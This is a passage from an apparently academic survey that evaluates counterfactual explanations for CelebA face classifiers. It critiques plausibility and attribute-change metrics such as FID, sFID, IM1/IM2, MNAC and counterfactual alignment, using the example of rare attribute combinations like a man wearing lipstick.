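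Baldness and moustaches got the highest necessity scores for an increase. These scores come from faces that the classifier had already labelled attractive, most of which were probably women's. In CelebA's group of youthful, feminine-coded images, Park and He estimate that 75 percent of the faces labelled female are marked "Attractive", against 28 percent of those labelled male. So the two scores probably depend heavily on images of bald women and women with moustaches, which were almost absent from the classifier's training data.

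A single score also hides differences between men and women. Park and He compared the youthful group with one whose typical features were facial hair, ageing and heavier faces. The odds of an "Attractive" label in the second group were about 0.28 times those in the youthful group for men and 0.02 times for women. The second group contained few women. These figures describe the labels rather than the effects of edits, but they give little reason to expect a moustache to have the same effect for both sexes.

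The paper is inconsistent about unintended changes. Its causal model assumes that attributes are independent, so adding a moustache should not change gender. Yet a figure caption presents changes in other attributes as evidence that the shift predictor samples from a more realistic distribution, while the conclusion lists as a drawback that the method "does not effectively disentangle the effects between attributes". If a moustache edit also makes a face more masculine, the effect of masculinity counts towards both the moustache score and the "Male" score.

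Alipour and colleagues checked the scores against a logistic regression that predicted attractiveness from the attribute values. The scores broadly matched its known coefficients, which shows that the method can recover the direction of an effect. But a logistic regression combines attributes in the same way for every input, much like the linear models for which Hooker and Mentch found no problem. The check would therefore miss the distortion most likely to affect a deep network.

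The sample was also small, at 200 generated faces. If half counted as attractive and all of those went into a necessity score near 50 percent, the score's margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way.

The scores still estimate how often this classifier changes its output when this shift predictor receives a given request, including the effects of anything else the edit changes. They can also help compare two attractiveness classifiers if both receive the same original and edited images, because the generator's faults are then the same for both. A very low score suggests that the attribute has little effect if it is plainly visible in the edited faces, though an unintended change could have cancelled its effect. The scores can't show how much a moustache alone affects the classifier's output on the faces it usually receives.

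### Rare inputs and real behaviour

One possible objection is that the classifier is a fixed function, so if it labels a man in lipstick female, that is how it behaves, however implausible the image. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept much of this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They write that there is no ambiguity about why a single trained model's confidence dropped, because someone replaced features in the input. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been in its training data means asking about a different model.

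Hase and colleagues still think such explanations mislead, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the explanation replaces it with a special placeholder that never appeared in this training. The training words can't determine the model's output on the placeholder, so that output depends largely on the model's design, random starting weights and training settings. They call the result "socially misaligned", meaning that it conveys a different kind of information than people think it does.

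The objection is right about prediction. An auditor who wants to know how a camera system will label a man in lipstick needs the system's actual output, even if the reason for it is arbitrary, which is one reason to probe rare inputs on purpose. Rare combinations can also reveal that a model relies on a feature when common combinations don't show it. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that one unrestricted measure of feature importance is zero exactly when the model doesn't depend on the feature.

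But concluding that the classifier has learned to associate lipstick with women requires more evidence, such as the same flip in classifiers with different random starts and architectures.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on counterfactual inputs as well. They added a copy of each text with most of its words removed and kept the original label, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The equivalent for a face classifier would be to add images of men with lipstick edited in, still labelled male, to its training data. The explanations would then describe the retrained classifier, so they wouldn't help someone auditing one already in use.

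### Photographs of men in makeup

Real photographs offer a way to check the edits. They have no generator artifacts, and a pair taken before and after makeup keeps the person the same. Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, in *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms* (2014), collected such pairs from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women. They cropped the images to the face and ran three gender classifiers of the time:

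| Classifier | Classified male before makeup | Classified male after makeup | Correct at first, then flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 68.3% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| AdaBoost | 78.3% | 30.0% | 70.2% |
| OpenBR | 55.0% | 15.0% | 75.8% |

Real makeup can flip these classifiers without a generator. But the tutorials don't isolate lipstick. The men also wore eye shadow and mascara and used foundation to hide facial hair, so even with real images, a flip could be credited to the wrong attribute. For their work on age, Chen and colleagues used another dataset, in which software had applied lipstick alone, eye makeup alone and full makeup to photographs of 51 women. Photographs of men wearing the same three kinds of makeup for real would come much closer to showing whether lipstick itself flips the classifiers.

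*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a smaller test of a deep network trained on CelebA. The saliency maps showed that the gender classifier relied mostly on the corners of the eyes, and the researchers suspected it was responding to eye makeup. They found a few photographs online of people with and without it. The classifier's confidence in "male" fell whenever the men wore makeup, sometimes enough to flip the label, especially for men of East Asian origin. Its confidence in "female" fell less when women wore no makeup. The test supports the direction of the effect, but it used too few pictures to give a useful estimate of the size.

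Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, trained gender classifiers on CelebA and tested them on men and women with and without lipstick. A standard classifier's accuracy averaged 86.6 percent across the four groups but was 53.9 percent on the worst one, which implies an average of about 97.5 percent on the other three. The worst group is probably men in lipstick. The other candidate is women without lipstick, but they make up 11 percent of CelebA, so an accuracy of 53.9 percent on them would keep overall accuracy below 95 percent, which is low for the gender label.

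The paper's own method, DebiAN, trains a second network to divide the images into groups on which the classifier performs unevenly, then gives more weight to images in the disadvantaged groups. It raised accuracy on the worst group to 61.7 percent and the four-group average to 88.5 percent. The training photographs were the same, so part of the classifier's behaviour on rare faces comes from how it was trained. Another method, PGI, averaged 56.0 percent on the worst group, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points over three random starts. Extrapolation would produce this kind of instability. But the standard classifier varied by only 1.2 points, so its poor result on this group is repeatable.

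These percentages depend on very few images. If the test split has its proportional share of men in lipstick, it contains about 54 such images, and DebiAN's improvement amounts to about four of them. Some of the 54 may also show women mislabelled as men. The test counts a correct "female" prediction for these images as an error, so the true accuracy on men in lipstick could be well above 53.9 percent.

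Li and colleagues also found a difference in a standard classifier's confidence across real, unedited photographs of women with long hair. DebiAN's second network separated photographs of the same woman by how much of her hair was visible, and the classifier was less confident that she was female when less hair showed. Pose and hairstyle also varied between the photographs, so the amount of visible hair may not be the whole cause.

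## Can image-level scores tell whether a counterfactual is plausible?

Researchers can check an edit against real photographs only when somebody has photographed the same combination of attributes, so they usually calculate a plausibility score instead. They calculate it from the image's pixels or from features that a neural network extracts. Many of these scores can detect a badly smeared mouth, but a rare combination of attributes is much harder to detect this way.

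### Comparing two sets of images

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of edited images with a set of real ones. InceptionV3, a network trained to recognise objects, turns each image into a list of features. If the real images have mean features $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the edited ones have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

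Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

FID can't be computed for a single image, because one image has no covariance. A few bad images in a large set also hardly affect it. If 1 percent of the edited images move a distance $\delta$ in the same direction in feature space, the mean moves by $0.01\delta$. FID's first term squares this shift, so the term is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if every image had moved that way. FID also ignores which edit came from which photograph. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) points out that a good generator could get a low FID with realistic images unrelated to the originals.

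Plain FID is also biased when the real images are the originals of the edited ones. Most pixels are the same in both sets, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect zero. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced sFID to correct this. They split the photographs into two sets, edit one, and compute FID against the other. They do this ten times and take the mean. Their results for DiME and their own method, ACE, show how much the correction matters:

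| Edit | DiME, FID | ACE, FID | DiME, sFID | ACE, sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | 3.17 | 1.27 | 4.89 | 3.97 |
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | 18.1 | 3.21 | 27.7 | 20.2 |
| Age, CelebA-HQ | 18.7 | 16.4 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

For smiles on CelebA-HQ, DiME's FID is more than five times ACE's, but its sFID is only 1.4 times as high. For age, where the table uses a version of ACE that makes broader changes, DiME has the lower sFID. Much of ACE's apparent realism under plain FID therefore came from pixels it did not change.

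The same bias can hide artifacts. Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE's unfinished images, some with visible artifacts, with versions that a diffusion model had cleaned up. For age edits, the unfinished images had a better FID (3.93 against 4.23) but a worse sFID (6.71 against 6.20). For smile edits, they again had a better FID, but the sFIDs were practically equal (4.63 and 4.61), so sFID doesn't reliably detect the artifacts.

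Two sets of unedited photographs would have a nonzero sFID, because any two samples differ, and small samples differ more. This makes values hard to compare between papers. For example, *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes splitting the dataset once and swapping the halves, which gives a mean of two scores instead of ten.

### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. If it was trained on faces, it should rebuild faces well and other images badly, so the reconstruction error $\lVert x'-AE(x')\rVert_2^2$ can serve as a plausibility score for a single image.

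Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, object that this error takes no account of the target class. In one of their examples, a search altered a handwritten 5 until the classifier read it as a 3. A penalty on reconstruction error had not prevented this, although the result still looked more like a 5. They proposed two scores that use separate autoencoders for the original class $y$ and the target class $y'$:

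$$\text{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_{y'}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-AE_y(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad
\text{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_{y'}(x')-AE(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}.$$

Here $AE$ is the autoencoder trained on all classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the image better than the original-class one does, and a low IM2 means the target-class autoencoder and $AE$ produce similar reconstructions.

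IM2 does not always separate plausible images from implausible ones. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) trained the autoencoders on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared real digits of the target class with random images from another dataset, EMNIST. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups, but IM2 did not. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that an almost completely black image got a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, presumably because a nearly empty image is easy to reconstruct.

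IM2 also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digit counterfactuals with pixels running from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1, retraining the autoencoders each time. On both scales, a generative method had a better IM2 than Van Looveren and Klaise's method. But a reader who took the two methods' scores from different scales could compare 1.47 with 0.53 (both multiplied by 100) and conclude the opposite.

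The scores did worst on faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues used three methods to add or remove makeup on CelebA-HQ. The first searched the pixels directly, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. The second was Van Looveren and Klaise's method, and the third used a reversible generative network. The last column gives the share of counterfactuals on which a separately trained classifier agreed with the one being explained.

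| Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Second classifier agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| Generative network | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

On faces, the generative network's edits looked the most realistic but had the worst IM1 and IM2 scores, by small margins. FID correctly ranked them first, though it was computed with features from a small classifier instead of InceptionV3. On handwritten digits, FID wrongly ranked the pixel search first, so its success on faces may not carry over to other data.

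Researchers still use IM1, including on handwritten digits in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026). Averaged over many digit images, IM1 has some value, but a difference of 0.05 in IM1 between face images means little.

### Neighbours and connecting paths

A more direct approach is to measure the distance from the edited image to the nearest training image, $\min_i d(x',x_i)$. This distance is hard to interpret by itself, because faces with unusual lighting or poses are far from their neighbours even when they are real. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ nearest training images to $x$, and $r_k(o)$ the distance from image $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then

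$$\rho_k(x)=\left[\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\max\{r_k(o),d(x,o)\}\right]^{-1},\qquad
\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}.$$

A value near 1 means that $x$ lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a much larger value means that it is an outlier. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) used a version with ten neighbours on handwritten digits and simple drawings, measuring the distance between images on their pixels.

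Pixel distance is a poor guide to realism in photographs. On average, a random photograph's squared distance to the mean of all photographs is half its squared distance to another random photograph. A blurred composite of thousands of faces can therefore be closer to most real faces than they are to one another, even though it lies well off the manifold.

For tables of attributes, *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) defines a value as plausible if it falls within the observed range and is not flagged as an outlier. The range check considers one attribute at a time, so it can't detect a rare combination. CelebA contains both values of "Male" and both values of lipstick, so all four pairings pass the range check, and only the outlier check could flag a rare one.

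Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual $e$ justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example $a$ and the classifier gives the same label along the whole path. In practice they replace the path with a chain of points $e_0=e,\dots,e_N=a$, where each step is shorter than $\epsilon$ and every point has the same label.

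To test the area around an input $x$, they find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, $a_0$, and draw a ball around $x$ that just reaches it. They fill the ball with random points, label them with the classifier, and keep those labelled like $a_0$. A clustering algorithm joins points less than $\epsilon$ apart. Groups that don't connect to $a_0$ get another chance, as the search widens to take in more training examples. The result is the share of counterfactual points that never connect:

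$$R_x=\frac{n_U}{n_U+n_J},$$

where $n_U$ points are unjustified and $n_J$ are justified. On a toy dataset, a random forest of three trees was 98 percent accurate, but the test still found a pocket with one class's label and none of its training examples.

Laugel and colleagues designed the test for data with few dimensions, and Schut and colleagues declined to use it on images because it doesn't scale. A 256-by-256 colour image, for example, has nearly 200,000 dimensions. With that many dimensions, almost all random points in a ball of radius $r$ lie close to its surface, and any two of them are about $1.41r$ apart. Since $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between a sampled point and its nearest neighbour, each step in a chain could be longer than the radius of the ball, and a chain with steps that long is no evidence about the images in between.

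Even a perfect connectedness test would not measure plausibility, because the path can pass through images of static or double exposures as long as the label stays the same. The test can detect an isolated quirk of the classifier, but a connected image may still be off the manifold.

### Why likelihood misleads

The likelihood of an image under a density model looks like the natural measure of plausibility, and Artelt and Hammer built their definition on it. Some models can calculate it exactly. Glow, for example, uses a reversible network $h$ to turn an image into a code $z=h(x)$ with a known, usually Gaussian, distribution. The image's log-likelihood is then

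$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(h(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the second term corrects for how much $h$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$ for an image of $D$ values, so a lower score means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers were more likely by an average of about 3,300 bits, or a factor of about $2^{3300}$.

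A model trained on CelebA also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Two other kinds of density model, trained on CIFAR-10, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, so unfamiliar images don't always score higher. House numbers still scored higher under a version of Glow in which the stretching term was the same for every image, so that term, which had seemed responsible, isn't needed to produce the effect. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain that version's result by the means and variances of the two datasets and the shape of the model's density.

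A Gaussian distribution shows how this can happen. The most likely code of 512 normally distributed numbers is all zeros. Its density is about $e^{256}$, or $10^{111}$, times that of a typical code, which has a length of 22.6. Yet random draws practically never come near it, because so little of the space lies there. In many dimensions, the most likely points can be unlike anything the distribution produces. Similarly, smooth images with little variation can have a high density under an image model that rarely generates them.

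One fix is to reject images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. This would catch many of the house-number images, whose likelihoods were systematically higher than those of the training images, but it would miss any strange image with an ordinary likelihood.

Later detectors have used the classifier's own uncertainty instead of a density. Schut and colleagues average the predicted probabilities of $M$ classifiers and calculate the entropy of the result:

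$$H(x')=-\sum_y \bar p(y\mid x')\log\bar p(y\mid x'),\qquad \bar p(y\mid x')=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x').$$

The entropy is high when the classifiers disagree or are all unsure, which should happen more often far from the training data. In a test on medical measurements, an ensemble of 50 classifiers, trained partly on adversarial examples, clearly separated real data from random noise, which a single classifier could not do. Noise is an easy case, though, and the data were short tables instead of images.

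Confidence can also be high where there are no data. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows this in two dimensions using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to decide which labels remain credible for a new input. The method accepts a counterfactual only if the target label is the only one left. The basic version chose a point farther past the decision boundary, where no data lay nearby. *CONFEX* fixes this by giving weight only to held-out examples near the candidate. If there are none, every label remains credible and the method rejects the point. In pixel space, this would reject nearly every image unless the neighbourhood were so wide that it was hardly local.

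### Discriminators and face detectors

A GAN's second network, the discriminator, already produces a realism score for any image. If it has learned perfectly, its score is

$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the densities of real and generated images. It should therefore be good at spotting faults that its own generator often produces. It has had no training on the faults of other editors, and nothing guarantees that it will recognise them. The formula is also a ratio, so an image that is rare in both sets can still score 0.5, the same as a common one.

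A face detector is a cruder check. The investigator runs it on every edited image and reports the fraction in which it finds no face, $N_{\text{no face}}/N$. Oueslati and colleagues' failure rates for C-VCE and L-DVCE count only images so damaged or oddly framed that the detector found no face. A face with smeared lips or a badly pasted beard would often pass. The detector may also miss faces in some unedited photographs, so the investigator should report the failure rate for the originals too.

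### A man in lipstick

Suppose an editor adds lipstick to a sharp, well-lit photograph of a man and leaves no artifacts. Based on label counts, the new combination is about 150 times rarer than the old one. An exact density model would reflect this, but a factor of 150 is only about 7 bits. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment, the average test photograph was 240 bits less likely than the average training photograph, although both came from CIFAR-10. Differences that large would hide a 7-bit penalty, and a slightly smoother background could easily outweigh it.

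Distance to the nearest neighbour would not detect the lipstick either. If the original photograph is in the training set, it is probably the nearest neighbour, and the edited image differs from it only at the lips. A connectedness test could probably find a path as well, by gradually blending the man's face into a woman's face that the classifier also labels female.

The discriminator might even score a man in lipstick higher than an ordinary face. If the generator produces men in lipstick as well as it produces other faces but only half as often as they appear in CelebA, a perfect discriminator would give them $1/(1+0.5)=0.67$, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary faces. A face detector should detect them easily. An ensemble's uncertainty might not help either, because Li and colleagues' standard classifier varied by only 1.2 points between random starts on the group that is probably men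 in lipstick, which suggests that retrained copies tend to make the same mistakes.

IM1 could flag the image because of the man's jaw and stubble rather than the lipstick. The target class is "female", and an autoencoder trained on women may reconstruct those features poorly. Suppose this gives the image an IM1 of 1.05 before the edit, and the lips account for 1 percent of each autoencoder's error. If lipstick then doubles the "male" autoencoder's error on the lips and changes nothing else, IM1 falls to 1.04, so the edited image counts as more plausible by this measure.

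FID and sFID score sets of images, so they can't score a single image of a man in lipstick. They would detect a whole set of such images only if the InceptionV3 features they use responded to that combination, and InceptionV3 learned those features from images of objects.

This argument rests entirely on how the scores work. The makeup experiment by Hvilshøj and colleagues comes closest to testing it, and shows that IM1 and IM2 can fail to separate good face edits from bad ones. But it reports averages over the whole test set, with no separate results for men, so it can't show how any score behaves on the rare combination.

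### Measuring more than closeness to the manifold

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, criticise the field's emphasis on these scores. They write that earlier work concentrated on small changes and closeness to the manifold, and measured that closeness "in an ad hoc fashion". They prefer a poor-quality image that correctly shows what the classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't. They instead propose measures of fidelity, understandability and sufficiency, three requirements taken from a 1993 list of requirements for explanations.

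For fidelity, they train a copy of the classifier from different starting weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also flip the copy:

$$\text{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{both flipped}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}.$$

A second fidelity measure, the dominant rate, applies when the investigator knows which of two features the classifier mainly uses. It equals how often the counterfactuals change that feature, divided by how often the feature actually dominates. It can exceed 100 percent, as it did in one experiment.

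For the other two requirements, they describe each edit by a list of changes $\Delta$, such as changes in the 40 CelebA attribute scores. Understandability becomes sparsity, and sufficiency becomes the diversity of two counterfactuals for the same image:

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|},\qquad \text{Diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2).$$

The average leaves out the largest change, so sparsity is 1 if only one attribute changes.

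Finally, they measure whether the explanations help to repair a faulty classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answers reviews the counterfactuals and corrects the training data, and the classifier learns again. The gain is the proportion of its errors that disappear:

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}}.$$

These results are percentages for a CelebA blond-hair classifier. FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME, and SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method.

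| Measure | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 51.0 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| Non-adversarial rate | 80.4 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 97.8 |
| Sparsity | 75.8 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Diversity | 46.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 | 75.5 |

DiME and SCE flipped about the same share of predictions, but more than a third of DiME's flips failed on the copy. In another test, the researchers added a small copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles. DiME flipped 88.5 percent of predictions, but only 12.4 percent of those flips worked on the copy. Its gain was 3 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for SCE. A diffusion model generated both sets of images, so restricting the search to its output was clearly not enough to prevent these failures.

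The comparison somewhat favours SCE. It searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, which should help when the test uses another copy, and it makes each counterfactual differ from the last. The results also give no reason to stop keeping counterfactuals near the data manifold. On a dataset of simple squares, removing the step that keeps SCE's images near the manifold cut the non-adversarial rate from 96.1 to 41.4 percent and the gain from 93.4 to 32.8.

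*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which reuses these measures, keeps "on the manifold" as the first of three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. It acknowledges that nobody can check the conditions directly in high dimensions when the manifold is unknown, so it uses substitutes, including the non-adversarial rate. This substitute is weak for a man in lipstick, because a copy of the classifier will probably have learned the same association between lipstick and women, and the edit could flip both models however rare the face is.

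## How can the resulting attribute combination be checked, by classifiers and by people?

Most image-level scores would not flag a cleanly rendered image of a man in lipstick, so an investigator has to check his attributes directly. The investigator runs a separate classifier for each attribute on the original and edited images, lists the attributes whose values changed, and counts the photographs in the dataset that have the resulting set of values. If there are any, it is worth looking at them to check their labels, and running the classifier under study on them to see whether it classifies them the same way as the edited face.

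### Scoring each attribute

Goldwasser and Hooker turn the list of changes into scores. If $g_a$ is the classifier for attribute $a$, the attribute's score is

$$s_a=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{R_a},$$

where $R_a$ is the width of the attribute's range, which is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute.

In an invented example, an edit adds lipstick to a photograph of a man. The classifier output rises from 0.03 to 0.91 for lipstick and from 0.20 to 0.65 for arched eyebrows, and falls from 0.98 to 0.70 for "Male". The scores, which are the changes in output, are 0.88, 0.45 and −0.28. All three outputs after the edit are above a cut-off of 0.5, so the combination to look up is a man with lipstick and arched eyebrows. The fall in the "Male" output still needs explaining. The edit may have softened his jaw, or the "Male" classifier may just be reacting to the lipstick.

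In their CelebA experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker fitted the attribute classifiers to the StyleGAN3 codes of 10,000 images, which takes much less computation than training a neural network for every attribute. But these classifiers use the code instead of the finished picture, so they can't detect faults introduced when the generator turns the code into a picture. Goldwasser and Hooker also left out "Male", "Young" and "Smiling" to concentrate on concrete features. That is sensible when explaining a gender classifier, but without "Male" the attribute list can't be used to detect that an edit has produced a man in lipstick.

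A list of attributes can also lack a label for an obvious change. In one gender counterfactual the hair became shorter, but the closest available label was wavy hair.

*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids a fixed list of attributes by using CLIP, which converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The method subtracts CLIP's numbers for the original image from those for the edited one. It does the same for pairs of phrases, one naming only the object and the other adding an attribute, and ranks the attributes by how well the text difference matches the image difference. The candidate attributes can come from a language model or a dictionary, so "short hair" could be among them. The investigator still couldn't look up a count, because nobody has labelled CelebA for hair length.

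### Counting the changes

Researchers often reduce the list to the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC):

$$\text{MNAC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a \mathbf{1}\big[O_a(x'_i)\neq O_a(x_i)\big],$$

where $O_a$ is the yes-or-no output for attribute $a$. The invented edit above would count as two changes. Most papers treat a low number as good.

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) shows why this can mislead. The paper introduced DiVE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space for several different counterfactuals to the same image, and compared it with two older methods on a classifier for "Young". A counterfactual was non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction without changing the person's apparent age, as measured by a separate network.

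| Method | Mean attributes changed | Non-trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.1% |
| xGEM+ | 6.92 | 18.6% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE, best version | 4.58 | 51.1% |

Progressive Exaggeration changed the fewest attributes, but nearly all its counterfactuals were trivial. They flipped the age classifier's prediction by changing the person's apparent age, which reveals little about what else the classifier uses.

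Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper that introduced DiME, object to MNAC for a related reason. Suppose a classifier relies on several correlated attributes. A method that reveals all of them gets a worse MNAC than one that can edit only the main attribute. They propose the correlation difference instead. For an edit aimed at attribute $q$, it compares two correlations for every other attribute $a$:

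$$\text{CD}=\sum_a\left|c_{qa}-c^{M}_{qa}\right|.$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the two labels in the dataset, and $c^{M}_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes that method $M$ makes to them. Lower is better. DiME had a clearly lower MNAC than DiVE for smile edits (3.72 against 4.63), but their correlation differences were almost the same (2.30 and 2.36). Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that MNAC exaggerated the lead of their own method, DiME.

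Correlation difference has the opposite problem because it rewards edits that reproduce the dataset's associations, whether or not the classifier uses them. Suppose an editor adds or removes lipstick perfectly and changes nothing else. In CelebA, lipstick has a correlation of −0.789 with "Male" and 0.802 with heavy makeup. If unchanged attributes count as having zero correlation with the edit, these two alone add 1.59 to the editor's score. An editor that also changed gender and makeup would get a lower score, which counts as better.

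Both measures are still in use. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) reports both, while *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still recommends changing only one concept per counterfactual. A low MNAC is the better goal when testing a named attribute such as lipstick. In an open-ended search, the right number of changes depends on how many attributes the classifier uses, which the investigator is trying to find out.

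### Counterfactual alignment

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, compare the change in each attribute with the change in the classifier under study, $f$. They encode a photograph as $z_0$ and move the code in the direction that lowers $f$'s output:

$$z_\lambda=z_0-\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(G(z_0))}{\partial z}.$$

The search increases $\lambda$ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. An attribute classifier $g$ then gets the score

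$$\text{relative change}=\frac{g(G(z_\lambda))-g(G(z_0))}{f(G(z_\lambda))-f(G(z_0))}.$$

A value of 1 means the two outputs fell equally, 0 means $g$ didn't change, and −1 means $g$ rose as much as $f$ fell. Both differences start from the reconstruction $G(z_0)$, so errors in encoding the photograph don't count as changes.

To test the measure, Cohen and colleagues built a smile classifier with a known bias by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier. On their example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 with the original smile classifier to 0.97 with the biased one, and the eyebrows in the counterfactual visibly changed. Because the eyebrow output had a weight of only 0.3, it accounted for about 29 percent of the drop in the biased classifier's output, not 97 percent. The test was also easy, because the same eyebrow classifier was used to introduce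 the bias and to measure it.

On real classifiers, averaged over 400 images per attribute, the measure sometimes differed from the correlations in the labels. Being male and having a big nose are strongly correlated in CelebA's labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but their alignment was low. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't exploit the association. If so, correlation difference would penalise a method for correctly leaving the nose unchanged. Smiling and having a pointy nose were weakly correlated in the labels, but their alignment was high.

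But low alignment can occur even when a classifier depends heavily on an attribute. Cohen and colleagues also tested a blond-hair classifier on blond men and on women without blond hair, where relying on gender leads to mistakes. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training designed to remove the association with gender raised the score to 0.93, so the original classifier had clearly relied on gender or something close to it. Yet its relative change for "Male" was only −0.081. The search probably changed the hair colour, and little else needed to change. The same could have happened with noses, or the autoencoder may have been poor at altering them.

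High alignment is also ambiguous because the face classifiers share one network and differ only in their final layer. A change that affects a shared internal feature can therefore shift the outputs for both "smiling" and "pointy nose", even if a person would see no smile in the image.

### When the attribute classifier is wrong

Attribute classifiers usually learn from the same kind of photographs as the classifier under study, so they can learn the same associations. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their outputs when they detect a beach. A counterfactual that adds a beach would lower both outputs without changing either animal.

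Classifier errors matter most for rare combinations. Li and colleagues' standard gender classifier was right on only 53.9 percent of the group that is probably men in lipstick. A similar classifier might label nearly half of the edited photographs of men in lipstick "not male". For those photographs, the investigator would look up women in lipstick and find about 95,000 images, instead of the about 545 images of men in lipstick. The edits would then pass the check because the classifier had mistaken a rare combination for a common one.

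Checking with a different kind of network may help. The DiVE paper started from a network trained to recognise individual people, with about ten times as much data, because it was less likely to share the classifier's biases. It was then trained for the attribute task on CelebA's labels, however, so it could relearn the associations in them. Twenty people also judged whether the main attribute was present in counterfactuals from DiVE and a competing method. Their answers correlated only weakly with the network's (0.17 to 0.37). Agreement was harder because the network's predictions had been uncertain for half of the original photographs, but the result is still weak support for using the network in place of people.

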